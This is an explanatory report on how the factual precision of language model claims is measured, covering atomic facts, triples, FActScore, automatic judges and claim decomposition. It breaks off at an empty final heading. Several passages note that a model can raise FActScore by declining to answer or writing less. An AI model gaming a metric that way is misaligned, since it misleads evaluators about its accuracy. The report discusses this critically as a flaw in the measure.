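# Measuring the factual precision of language model claims, triple by triple

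## Triples, source support and truth

Factual precision is the share of the claims in a language model's output that a checker accepts. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can write fluent text whether or not the text is accurate, and a long answer often mixes correct and incorrect statements. A single grade for the whole answer hides that mixture. Researchers therefore split the output into small claims, judge each one separately, and divide the number they accept by the total. If a checker accepts fifteen of the twenty claims in an answer, the answer's factual precision is 75%.

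Saying that a claim "holds up" can mean that a particular document supports it or that it is true. Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that two evaluations can both use that word, and even the same yes-or-no label, while measuring different things.

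### The parts of a measurement

The usual unit is the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information and can be judged separately. "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867" contains three: her profession, birthplace and year of birth. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that about 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information.

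A triple is a claim written as (head, relation, tail), such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), where the relation links the head to the tail. The form comes from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. In *REFCHECKER*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) used the form to check ordinary model responses.

Because triples have a fixed form, they can also be malformed, meaning that the relation does not fit the head and tail, whatever the source contains. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area). In medical vocabularies a finding site is a part of the body, so this triple is malformed even if the source discusses diabetes in cities.

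A measurement usually involves two language models. The subject model produces the claims, and the judge accepts or rejects them by checking them against the source, which is a text or collection of texts. Background knowledge (also "parametric knowledge") is what a model has stored from its training, as opposed to what its prompt contains. The subject model may use its background knowledge to make a claim that is absent from the source, and the judge may accept that claim because of its own background knowledge.

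Precision also differs from recall, which is the share of what should be in the output that is there. A biography with only three claims, all correct, has perfect precision but is nearly useless. Min and colleagues score a model by the average share of a response's atomic facts that a chosen source supports. They acknowledge that this score measures only precision, and that a model can raise it by writing less or declining to answer.

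### Support and truth are separate questions

Whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. Claims that are supported and true are uncontroversial, and so are claims that are unsupported and false, such as an invented date. People disagree about claims that are supported but false or unsupported but true.

A claim is supported but false when the source itself is wrong. Min and colleagues found an example when they checked PerplexityAI, a search-based system, against Wikipedia. The system generated the claim that Sajid Nadiadwala won "various" debut-director awards for the 2014 film *Kick*. Wikipedia had a sentence with the same claim, but the citation did not support it, and a table in Wikipedia correctly listed a single award. The human annotators rejected the claim, but a judge given only the faulty sentence would have had good reason to accept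 it.

Unsupported but true claims are far more common, at least in news summaries. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) describe an article that mentions only a "Mr Juncker". The summarization model BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", and both the title and the first name are correct. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items from 800 BART summaries. The source supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and not factual, and the remaining 1.9% misrepresented something in the document. If each item is one claim, precision is about 68% when only supported items count as correct and about 83% when true additions count too. The second figure may be a little low, because the annotators marked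 an item as non-factual whenever they could find nothing online to settle it.

A claim can be unsupported because the source contradicts it or because the source doesn't address it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the standard terms for these cases. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot verify and that may well be accurate. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction with the labels Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral, using Neutral for claims the source doesn't address.

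Valjakka and colleagues express the difference in symbols, with R as the reference text and c as a claim. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Their faithfulness criterion flags an answer as a hallucination if R ⊭ c for even one claim, which includes any claim that R doesn't address. Their factual-correctness criterion flags it only if R ⊨ ¬c for some claim, or if some specific, checkable claim is untrue. A correct answer with a true detail missing from R is therefore flagged under the faithfulness criterion only.

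Two standards for accepting a single claim reflect the distinction between source support and truth. Under the context-only standard, a judge accepts a claim only if the given source supports it. The general-truth standard also allows claims that the judge considers generally true, as long as the source does not contradict them.

The general-truth standard is looser than its name suggests, because it only adds a second way to pass. A judge that applied both standards consistently could never give a lower score under this one than under the other. A false claim passes both standards if the source supports it, although it would fail Valjakka and colleagues' factual-correctness criterion. A true claim that the source wrongly contradicts fails both standards. "Generally true" means true according to the judge's background knowledge, which can be out of date or mistaken.

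One can also record both whether the source supports each claim and whether the claim is true, and decide later which to count. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models a short data brief about a neighbourhood and labelled each claim in their answers by origin (the brief or outside knowledge) and by correctness. In Perez's made-up Paris example, two claims are wrong for different reasons. "Over 90 restaurants" misreads the brief, which lists 79, while "three metro stations" is invented, since the brief has no transit data. Perez uses a separate label, "recall", for a correct mention of the Marais district, which the brief does not name. Perez treats the brief as correct wherever it conflicts with the world, so this scheme has no label for a false claim that the brief supports either.

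### Which use needs which standard

The right standard depends on what the output is for. Someone who reads a summary in place of a document wants to know what the document says, and each entry in a database extracted from texts should be traceable to the passage it came from. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) applies a strict version of the context-only standard. Its system stores each extracted property with the chunk of text behind it, and the score is the fraction of extracted properties that their own chunks support. A simpler baseline system had to return a supporting quotation with each property. If an exact text search could not find the quotation in the input, the property counted as unfaithful, even if it was true.

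An answer from memory is different because the person asking has supplied no document. It makes little sense to mark a model down for adding a correct year to a correct name because a short answer key contained only the name. Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, and that factual correctness is the target for open questions. Benchmark designers have also begun to test these uses separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has separate tests for grounding in a given document, knowledge stored in the model and answers written with a search tool, although it combines the results into one score.

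*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) rejects the strict view of summaries. It defends unsupported content that improves a summary, so long as the content is factual given the document and the associated background knowledge. Cao and colleagues agree, and the Juncker example supports them, since the reader is better off knowing his title. But readers cannot tell a helpful addition from a harmful one without looking outside the document, and only slightly more than half of the unsupported additions in Cao and colleagues' data were true. The case for the strict standard seems stronger still for a database whose selling point is that every entry has a traceable origin.

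No one can check a claim against the world directly. Hu and colleagues use Wikipedia paragraphs as a stand-in when they test models' answers from memory. Min and colleagues go further, dropping the idea of a single global truth and arguing that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. In practice, a claim counts as "true in the world" if a larger source supports it or if it agrees with the judge's background knowledge. A sceptical reader can at least consult the larger source.

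### One passage, five triples

Belova and colleagues built GraphMERT, a small model that extracts a medical knowledge graph from research abstracts about diabetes. One of their examples starts from a passage on non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD). According to the passage, NAFLD is a main cause of chronic liver disease, and flavonoids, a group of natural compounds, have attracted interest in managing it because of their effects on metabolism, inflammation and oxidative stress. The passage then describes naringenin as "a citrus-derived flavonoid" with potential anti-inflammatory and antioxidant properties, and breaks off at "which may".

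The system produced five triples from this passage. For each head and relation, GraphMERT proposed twenty word fragments for the tail, and a larger language model assembled them into a term. The fragments reflect patterns from the whole training collection as well as the passage, so a tail can name something that isn't in the passage. The labels below are an illustrative reading of the displayed text, not verdicts from GraphMERT's judges.

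| Triple | Displayed passage | Context-only | General-truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (naringenin, isa, flavonoid) | stated outright | accept | accept |
| (naringenin, plays_role, therapeutic role) | implied, with hedges | accept | accept |
| (naringenin, has_disposition, flavonoid) | malformed | reject | reject |
| (NAFLD, cause_of, fibrosis) | absent | reject | accept |
| (NAFLD, associated_with, obesity) | absent | reject | accept |
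| **Factual precision** | | **2/5 = 40%** | **4/5 = 80%** |

The score doubles although the output is the same five triples. Only the rule for accepting them has changed.

The "isa" triple passes on any reading, and *Potential Effects of Naringenin on Hepatic Lipid Accumulation and Lipogenesis-Related Gene Expression* (2026), a rat study, also classes naringenin as a citrus flavonoid. The has_disposition triple contains the same two terms but fails. GraphMERT takes its relations from established medical vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. SNOMED International's *Substance Defining Attributes* defines a disposition as a behaviour that a substance exhibits in the right context, and its *Substance Attribute Summary* limits the relation's values to the vocabulary's list of dispositions. A flavonoid is a type of substance, not a behaviour. A judge that checked only whether the passage connects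 naringenin with flavonoids might accept the triple, and the two scores would then be 60% and 100%.

The other labels are debatable. "Therapeutic role" is vague, and the passage mentions only potential effects. A stricter judge could reject that triple under both standards, which would give 20% and 60%. The fibrosis triple rests on a familiar account of liver disease. *Metabolic Impact of Flavonoids Consumption in Obesity* (2020) describes how fat accumulation, together with inflammation and oxidative stress, can lead to fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. A specialist might still object to "cause_of". Belova and colleagues list overstated causality among their own system's faults, for instance in (diabetes mellitus, cause_of, tuberculosis). Diabetes raises the risk of tuberculosis, but a bacterium causes it.

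The score also depends on how much text counts as the source. The passage matches the opening of the abstract of *Effects of naringenin supplementation in overweight/obese patients with non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* (Naeini, Namkhah and colleagues, 2021), a clinical trial plan. In the full abstract, the broken sentence ends by suggesting that naringenin may protect against the disease, and the trial's participants are overweight or obese patients who have it. A lenient judge could take that as support for the obesity triple, which would bring the context-only score to 60%. The article's introduction explicitly names obesity as a risk factor and lists advanced fibrosis among the conditions that NAFLD covers. With the whole article as the source, the same judge might give a context-only score of 80%.

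### Extract, judge, aggregate

Most methods for measuring factual precision follow three steps. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets them out for long responses.

1. **Extract.** A model splits the output into claims that a checker can verify one at a time. When the output is already a knowledge graph, its triples are the claims.
2. **Judge.** The judge receives each claim together with evidence and returns a label. The evidence may be a fixed passage, as in the naringenin example, or text that a search component retrieves for that claim.
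3. **Aggregate.** A rule turns the labels into a result for the whole output.

Each step involves choices, including the last, which combines the labels into a result. Hu and colleagues report the proportions of Entailment, Neutral and Contradiction labels, and suggest assigning them values of 1, 0 and −1 if a single number is needed. When they compare their method with ones that grade whole responses, they use a zero-tolerance rule, which gives each response the worst label among its claims. A similar rule that failed any output with a rejected claim would fail the five naringenin triples as a whole under both standards, and the difference between 40% and 80% would be lost.

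## The FActScore method and its first results

FActScore, short for "Factual precision in Atomicity Score", is a widely used version of this three-step procedure. Min and colleagues introduced it in 2023. They defined the score, paid people to work it out by hand for three AI systems, and then built automatic judges to imitate those people. The human scores showed how far off each automatic judge was. One judge had no source and relied on background knowledge alone, so the study was also an early test of how much the source matters.

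### The formula

Let M be the subject model, C the source and y the response that M gives to a prompt. A is the list of atomic facts in y. The score of that one response is:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) ÷ (number of facts in A)

The FActScore of M is the average of f(y) over all the prompts to which M responds.

FActScore is an average over responses, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes two biographies, and the source supports 9 of the 10 facts in one and 20 of the 40 facts in the other. They score 90% and 50%, so the FActScore is 70%, even though the source supports only 29 of the 50 facts, or 58%.

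The condition that M responds leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer, because the score divides by the number of facts and a refusal contains none. Since refusing can raise the score, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) similarly uses FActScore to check responses against Wikipedia and separately counts all the facts in a response, right or wrong, to measure how informative it is.

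The software package that Min and colleagues released departs from the formula. By default, it lowers the score of any response with fewer than ten facts. The code (Min, 2023) multiplies the score of such a response by exp(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of facts, so a response with five facts and no errors scores about 37%. The package also does not detect refusals unless the user turns that feature on. It reports the score both with and without the length penalty, so anyone comparing two published FActScores needs to know which figure each one is.

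### Three assumptions

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that information in the source does not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they thought the pair roughly met these conditions. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers many people and is fairly consistent. They say the method does not suit nuanced or debatable claims, or sources whose texts often disagree.

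Equal weighting is the easiest assumption to doubt. A wrong profession lowers a biography's score by the same amount as a wrong minor film credit. How a model splits sentences also affects the weights. A worked example in Min and colleagues' splitting prompt breaks a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight facts. Five are increasingly long versions of the statement that he became an astronaut, so a response could earn up to five credits for what a reader would call one or two pieces of information. The example also introduces an error. Collins is the back-up command module pilot for the Gemini 7 mission in the original sentence, but one of the listed facts omits the word "back-up".

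*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. The verdict on such a fact can depend on which page, or which part of a page, the checker reads.

### Why the score depends on a chosen source

Min and colleagues prefer to check claims against a trusted source rather than a single global truth. This is practical because sources often conflict. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses the source in advance, so the checker doesn't have to decide which one to believe. In this report's terms, FActScore applies the context-only standard, with the whole of Wikipedia as the context.

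A FActScore depends on both the model and the source used to check it. In a small trial, Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on language processing and checked the answers against the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of publications. The summaries scored 66.2% when people checked them and 73.6% with the automatic method. Comparing either score with ChatGPT's score for biographies is not very meaningful, because both the task and the source are different.

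Because of this choice, a true fact missing from the source counts against the model just as much as an invented one. How much this matters depends on how complete the source is, which Min and colleagues tested in their human study.

### The human study of 2023

The researchers picked 183 people who had both a Wikipedia page and an entry in Wikidata, a companion database of facts. They sampled evenly from the twenty combinations of five levels of fame and four regions of the world, so that obscure people would be well represented. They asked three systems for a biography of each person. ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, wrote without consulting outside sources, while PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine.

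InstructGPT first split each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the list, splitting 18% of the facts further and merging 34%. Freelance fact-checkers then labeled each fact Supported if Wikipedia showed it to be correct, Not-supported if Wikipedia contradicted it or did not settle it, and Irrelevant if it no longer belonged in the biography. The checkers were told to search Wikipedia widely and to ignore their own knowledge and every other source. The work cost about $4 per biography.

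| System | Prompts answered | Facts per response | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | **42.5%** | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | **58.3%** | 90% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | **71.5%** | 88% |

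The label percentages include refusals, but the FActScore excludes them. ChatGPT's FActScore of 58.3% is its 50.0% of supported facts divided by the 85.8% of prompts it answered. Counting each refusal as zero would have lowered its score to 50.0%.

Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score whether or not they are true. Some are irrelevant because they depend on an earlier mistake. A biography of the singer Ylona Garcia said she had appeared in a television show, but the checkers found no support for this, so the further fact that the programme was a TV show became irrelevant. Others are about the wrong person. A request for a biography of John Estes, for example, produced a sentence about the actor William Estes. PerplexityAI was especially prone to including irrelevant facts because it often copied search results that had little to do with the request. If irrelevant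 facts were excluded, the scores calculated from the label percentages would be about 49% for InstructGPT, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI's actual score of 71.5% therefore partly reflects how well it kept to the subject.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also did worse later in a biography than at the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that early facts such as nationality and profession appear more often in training data, and that an early mistake can lead to later ones.

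Newer systems have long since replaced the ones these numbers describe. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that used FActScore's biography prompts but had another OpenAI model, o3, check claims against the web instead of Wikipedia. The accompanying chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, shows that 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong when it answered without browsing, compared with 24.2% of o3's. Because the checking procedure changed, the implied precision of 96.3% is not comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3%. Still, 3.7% is close to the estimated 3.3% of Wikipedia facts that contradict something else in Wikipedia, so these conflicts, which hardly mattered in 2023, could noticeably distort a comparison between newer models.

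### Where the labels were uncertain

Two checkers worked independently on 10% of the data and agreed on about 91% of the facts overall. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to facts that are debatable, contrary to the first assumption. One such fact was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia page is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" and links him with the metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier. Another 5% of the disagreements came from conflicts within Wikipedia. The text about the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table on the same page gave 2008. Mistakes by the checkers accounted for 21%.

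The label Not-supported also covers different situations. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact. In another seven, the checkers read the whole page, did not find the fact, and inferred that the page would have mentioned it if it were true. These seven included an actress's part in a well-known film, where the inference is reasonable, and a donation to charity, where it is weaker. *It's All Training* (2026) uses a version of FActScore with separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive facts. The score is still the share of all facts that are supported, so the separate labels do not change it.

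Min and colleagues checked how often true statements were marked as unsupported because of gaps in Wikipedia. They took 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about rare or very rare people and searched the entire web for them. They found support for three. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation. Google Books listed the memoir, but Wikipedia did not mention it.

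Three out of 30 is 10%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The effect on a score depends on how many facts are unsupported. For the most obscure people, where ChatGPT scored 16%, counting a tenth of the unsupported facts as true would add at most about eight points. The correction would be smaller for famous people, since fewer facts lack support and Wikipedia presumably has fewer gaps. The context-only standard therefore undercounted true facts in this study, but far too few to explain ChatGPT's low score on obscure people. Cao and colleagues found a much higher share of true additions in news summaries, where the source was a single article rather than an encyclopedia.

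### Four automatic judges

At $4 per biography, human checking is too expensive for routine use. The automatic version takes InstructGPT's list of atomic facts, without human corrections, and gives each fact to a judge. Min and colleagues compared four ways of judging. For those that prompt a language model, they tried both ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

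**No-context LM** gives the judge only the atomic fact followed by "True or False?", so the judge must rely on its background knowledge. This differs slightly from the general-truth standard, which rejects a claim that the source contradicts, because here the judge has no source.

**Retrieve→LM** divides Wikipedia pages into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a search component to pick the five passages from the person's own page that best match the fact. The prompt contains those passages, then the fact, then the same question. Min's code also includes an instruction for the judge to answer "based on the given context", but it doesn't specify what the judge should do if the context doesn't address the fact.

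In both cases the method compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to "True" and "False". ChatGPT did not provide these probabilities, so the code looks for the two words in its reply instead. If it finds neither, it accepts the fact unless the reply contains a word such as "not", "cannot" or "unknown", so a reply with no verdict can raise the score.

**Nonparametric probability**, or NP, judges a fact without asking a question. It uses a fill-in-the-blank model from *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary model of this kind chooses a missing word from a fixed vocabulary, so its choice can reflect whatever was common in its training. This one can fill the blank only with something it finds in a collection of texts. NP hides one token of the fact at a time, measures how probable the hidden token is given the retrieved text, and averages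 the results. It accepts the fact if the average is above 0.3.

**Retrieve→LM + NP** combines two methods and accepts a fact only if both accept it, so its score can never be higher than either method's alone. This makes the estimate more accurate when the separate methods are too lenient, but less accurate when they are already about right.

The table gives the FActScores that each method estimated for the 183 people, in percent.

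| Judge and method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human checkers** | **42.5** | **58.3** | **71.5** |
| ChatGPT, No-context LM | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, Retrieve→LM | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT, Retrieve→LM + NP | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA, No-context LM | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA, Retrieve→LM | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Inst-LLaMA, Retrieve→LM + NP | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
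| NP alone | 57.3 | 72.0 | 72.9 |

### What the judge did without a source

With ChatGPT as the judge, removing the source raised InstructGPT's score from 47.6% to 82.1% and ChatGPT's own from 65.1% to 90.1%, but hardly changed PerplexityAI's. Human checkers had ranked PerplexityAI first and InstructGPT last, whereas the judge without a source ranked ChatGPT first and PerplexityAI last. With retrieval, the same judge ranked the three models in the same order as the human checkers.

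Most of the gap between the judge's scores and the checkers' lower scores must come from the judge accepting false statements. Their different instructions are unlikely to explain it, although the judge was asked whether each fact was true and the checkers had to reject true facts that Wikipedia lacked. If every fact the checkers labelled Supported or Irrelevant in ChatGPT's biographies were true, that would account for about 68% of the facts. To reach the judge's 90.1%, nearly 70% of the Not-supported facts would also have to be true, but the web search found support for only 10% of its sample.

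Min and colleagues' explanation is that the judge had not memorised every fact about the people in question. That alone would not make it lenient, since a judge could just as well reject claims it did not recognise. Inst-LLaMA did lean towards rejection with PerplexityAI, giving it 36.8%. The two models evidently responded differently when they did not know a fact, and this affected the scores. It may also have mattered that ChatGPT was judging its own biographies in one column and those of a closely related model in another, since a judge cannot notice misconceptions it shares with the subject model. PerplexityAI took much of its material from web searches, which the judge's memory was less likely to match.

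Retrieval helped a great deal, but some errors remained. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that ChatGPT misjudged even with retrieved passages. In 21 cases the passages contained no direct evidence, often because checking the fact required reading a whole page, for instance to confirm that an actor was not in a certain film. In five cases ChatGPT answered incorrectly because of other passages, but correctly when given only the relevant one. It misjudged only one fact when given just the relevant passage.

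### Samuel Oboh

Background knowledge can also interfere when the judge has a source. Human checkers in the study had marked the atomic fact "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" as unsupported. Wikipedia described Oboh as a Canadian architect. Inst-LLaMA accepted the fact both without a source and with retrieved passages in the prompt. So did Self-check LM, which compares a fact with several other responses from the same subject model. Min and colleagues attribute these errors to a strong association between the name and the nationality. NP rejected the fact because the text it searched had "Canadian" where the claim had "Nigerian".

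Oboh was born in Lagos and moved to Canada in 2003, so a reader who knew this might well call him Nigerian or Nigerian-Canadian. The judge was wrong under the context-only standard, because the passage gave it no grounds for accepting the claim. Under the general-truth standard, the answer depends on whether "Canadian" contradicts "Nigerian", and it need not for someone who may hold two nationalities. The judge still checked the claim poorly, because it would presumably have accepted the same claim about a man with the same name who was born in Edmonton.

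Across the whole data set, adding NP to Inst-LLaMA's retrieval method made it better at finding unsupported facts for all three subject models. Adding NP did not help with ChatGPT as the judge, and Min and colleagues think this is because ChatGPT was less affected by prior associations or distracting passages. Asking the judge "True or False?" worked better than having it answer a question about the fact and comparing answers.

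### Good totals from bad verdicts

There are two ways to grade an automatic judge, and in this study they favoured different judges. The error rate is the difference between the judge's FActScore and the human one, in percentage points. It concerns only the total. The other measure, F1, looks at individual facts and asks how well the judge finds the unsupported ones. If G is the set of facts that people marked as unsupported and P is the set that the judge rejected, then:

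precision = |P ∩ G| ÷ |P|

recall = |P ∩ G| ÷ |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision here describes the judge's rejections, not the factual precision of the subject model. It drops when the judge rejects correct facts, and recall drops when the judge accepts incorrect ones.

In a hypothetical biography with 100 facts, the source supports 60. One judge rejects 30 of the 40 unsupported facts and accepts everything else. Its F1 on unsupported facts is about 86%, but all ten of its mistakes are in the same direction, so the resulting score is 70%, ten points too high. A second judge wrongly accepts 12 unsupported facts and wrongly rejects 12 supported ones. Its F1 is only 70%, but its mistakes cancel out, so the resulting score is exactly 60%.

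A judge that is worse at checking single facts can still give a more accurate total. ChatGPT with retrieval had F1 scores of 87.5%, 80.2% and 65.8% on the facts from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, while Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and NP had only 83.2%, 70.5% and 53.3%. Yet the Inst-LLaMA combination's totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were off by 1.4 and 0.4 points, compared with 5.1 and 6.8 for ChatGPT as a judge. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which raised its totals. For PerplexityAI, ChatGPT's total was closer, off by 0.8 points compared with 9.9 for the Inst-LLaMA combination.

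A low error rate can be weak evidence that a judge is good. A judge that guessed at random would rate about 50% of any model's facts as supported, which would be 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. Inst-LLaMA without a source did only slightly better, at 7.1 and 7.8 points off. F1 rises with the number of unsupported facts, so a judge that rejects every fact gets an F1 of 71.4% on InstructGPT's facts but 30.9% on PerplexityAI's. F1 scores can therefore be compared between judges of the same subject model, but not between subject models. ChatGPT without a source had a lower F1 than random guessing on both InstructGPT's facts (40.0% against 52.2%) and ChatGPT's (25.4% against 45.0%).

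Min and colleagues claim an error rate below 2%, but no single method in their results achieves that for all three subject models. Getting below 2% means choosing the best judge for each model, which requires already knowing the human score. They acknowledge that the best judge varies, and recommend running both ChatGPT with retrieval and the Inst-LLaMA combination on any new model.

Which measure matters depends on the purpose. Ranking models requires totals that are right, or at least wrong by similar amounts, so mistakes in individual verdicts do no harm if they cancel out. That doesn't help someone deleting bad entries from a knowledge graph, who needs the individual verdicts to be right.

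### From three models to twelve

Min and colleagues then scored twelve language models and human-written biographies on a new set of 500 people. Having people check all 6,500 biographies would have cost $26,000. The human-written biographies scored higher than any model's, and within each model family the larger models did better.

The two recommended judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. The scores themselves differed much more. ChatGPT with retrieval gave GPT-4 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%, while the Inst-LLaMA combination gave them 59.9% and 60.4%. The judges therefore ranked these two models in opposite orders, though by small margins. This swap barely affected the correlation because the models' scores ranged widely, from about 16% to 73%.

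### OpenFActScore

The original method depends on commercial models that their owner can change or withdraw. InstructGPT splits the text into facts in both recommended versions. The original LLaMA weights have also become hard to obtain. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) adapted the method to work with any suitable model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They kept most of the original code, including the retrieval of five Wikipedia passages and the "True or False?" question. They moved the general instructions into a system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task, and told the judge to check each fact against the given text and answer in one word.

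They tested four models, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, on both steps. For splitting, they measured how similar in meaning each model's atomic facts were to the human-corrected ones. Gemma scored 0.867, Olmo 0.864 and Llama 3.1 0.813, where higher is better. Qwen scored only 0.619, apparently because it explained its reasoning at length instead of just listing facts.

They used Min and colleagues' human labels as the standard for judging. The table shows the resulting FActScores in percent, with the sum of the three errors in the last column.

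| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human checkers** | **42.5** | **58.3** | **71.5** | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

All four judges ranked the three systems in the same order as humans did. Gemma's errors total 12.2 points, close to the original judges' totals of 12.7 for ChatGPT with retrieval and 11.7 for the Inst-LLaMA combination. Olmo split text well but judged far too leniently, which suggests that splitting and judging need separate tests. Lage and Ostermann reported no F1 scores for judging, so we can't tell from their results how many of Gemma's individual verdicts were right.

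For the complete system, Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo to split and Gemma to judge. Olmo was slightly worse than Gemma at splitting, but its developers have published its training data as well as the model. They then rescored ten of the models from the earlier comparison, using the same biographies. The new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from each of the original versions, and they ranked the models in the same order as ChatGPT with retrieval had.

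OpenFActScore gave every model a lower score. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, 23 points below its score from ChatGPT with retrieval and almost 10 below its score from the Inst-LLaMA combination. InstructGPT scored 35.9%, compared with 52.8% and 41.7%. Gemma's scores had not been nearly so low when it judged facts that people had corrected, and its score for InstructGPT had been too high. The new splitting step is therefore a likely cause, though Lage and Ostermann did not test it separately. Correlation cannot reveal this kind of shift, since it would stay at exactly 1 if a new judge halved every score. OpenFActScore can replace the original for ranking models, but the same biographies may score 50% on one and 73% on the other.

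## Turning a model's text into triples

The method that splits a model's answer into claims affects the score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested this on the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from twelve models. They changed only the splitting method, keeping the text, the source and the judge the same, and both the FActScore and the number of claims changed. The original sentences supported an average of 20.0 claims per biography from one method and 42.3 from another.

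### One sentence, three kinds of claim

Suppose a model writes of Tarivex, a fictional diabetes drug, "Canada approved it in 2021, but not for people with severe kidney disease." The sentence contains a place, a date and a qualification, and "it" refers to the drug named in an earlier sentence. According to the source, Canada approved the drug in 2022 and the United States approved it in 2021. The qualification about kidney disease matches the source.

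| Unit | Claim | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Canada approved it in 2021, but not for people with severe kidney disease | reject | **0%** |
| Atomic facts | Canada approved it | accept | |
| | Canada approved it in 2021 | reject | |
| | Canada did not approve it for people with severe kidney disease | accept | **67%** |
| Triples | (Tarivex, approved in country, Canada) | accept | |
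| | (Tarivex, approved in year, 2021) | accept | |
| | (Tarivex, not approved for, people with severe kidney disease) | accept | **100%** |

The model made one mistake, and the score is 0%, 67% or 100% depending on the unit. The whole sentence keeps the date, the negation and the condition together, but a single verdict can't show which part is wrong. The atomic facts isolate the wrong date, but a judge that sees them without the earlier sentence can't tell what "it" refers to. The triples name the drug but separate the year from the country, so the judge can accept 2021 because of the American approval. An extractor could prevent this by writing (Tarivex, approved in Canada in, 2021), but many knowledge graphs allow only relations from a fixed list, which may not include one so specific.

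A general problem with triples is that their truth can change over time. Hu and colleagues mention (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018, false in 2022, and true again in 2026. Negation is also easy to lose, because it has to be included in the relation. In *KGCQual*, Misra, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) gave the rule-based extraction program ClausIE a sentence about a drug company that had neither received regulatory approval nor secured funding. ClausIE returned triples in which the company had done both. A judge comparing these triples with an accurate source would reject them, and the model that wrote the correct sentence would lose points for the extractor's mistake.

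Misra and colleagues developed a measure of extraction quality on which 0 is perfect. It first gave those two triples a score of 0.19, which is excellent on their scale. The score worsened to 0.58 when they added a check for negation. They also tested eight extraction systems, including three large language models, on three datasets. The systems scored worse on relations than on entities in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The ranking of the systems is less reliable, because GPT-4o mini comes first in one table and last in another for the same dataset.

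### RefChecker and the choice of triples

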